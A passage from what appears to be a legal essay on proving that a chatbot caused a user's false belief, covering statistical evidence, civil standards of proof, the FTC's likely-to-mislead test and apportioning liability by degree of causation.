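Statistical evidence creates a different problem because it may not show whose belief the chatbot caused. In the example of the vague chatbot with ten million users, the chance that any particular believer owed her belief to it was about 3%. That alone would be far too low in an ordinary civil case, where a claimant has to show that her version is more likely than not. A record of her conversation might help by showing that she had believed the opposite until the chatbot answered her. The FTC would not need such a record, because its standard is whether something is likely to mislead consumers, not who was misled.

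Contribution also affects how much a defendant pays. In some negligence and product liability cases, courts divide the loss according to each side's fault and the strength of its causal connection with the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as evidence that the law recognises degrees of causation. A company that pays less for this reason is still liable for helping to cause the harm.
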